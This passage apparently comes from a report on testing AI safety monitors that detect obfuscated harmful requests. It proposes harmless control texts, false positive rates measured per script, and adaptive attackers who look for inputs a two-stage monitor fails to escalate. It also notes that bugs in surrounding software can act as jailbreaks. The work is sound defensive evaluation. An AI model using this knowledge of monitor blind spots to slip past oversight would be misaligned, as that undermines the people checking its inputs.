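The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their effectiveness and limits poorly. Better tests would help. A test of altered harmful text should include harmless text with the same alterations, such as a cookery question in the same cipher or a student's chemistry question with the same typos. Leaving out these controls is the most common omission and the easiest to correct, and it is why Youstra and colleagues' figures are so hard to interpret. The test should also record whether the protected model understood each altered request, so that gibberish doesn't count for or against a monitor.

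The controls should come from several scripts. An invisible character that is suspicious in English may be correct spelling in Persian, and a tokenizer that keeps English words whole may break Amharic into bytes. An overall false positive rate can hide errors in a single script. If 0.01% of a service's messages were in Amharic and the monitor flagged every one of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Measuring a separate rate for each script requires a lot of text, however. A tester needs about 6,000 harmless samples in a script to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate there is below 0.05%, even if the monitor flags none of them.

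Every detection rate should come with the false positive rate at the same threshold, measured on both altered and clean text. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat before comparing them, which prevents a classifier from looking better just because it refuses more. For rare failures, a report should give the counts and an interval as well as the ratio between two rates.

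Finally, the attackers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt to it. Youstra and colleagues didn't test this, which they list as a limitation. With a two-stage monitor, attackers should be able to search specifically for attacks that the first stage fails to escalate. They should also attack the complete service rather than the classifier alone, because Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks.
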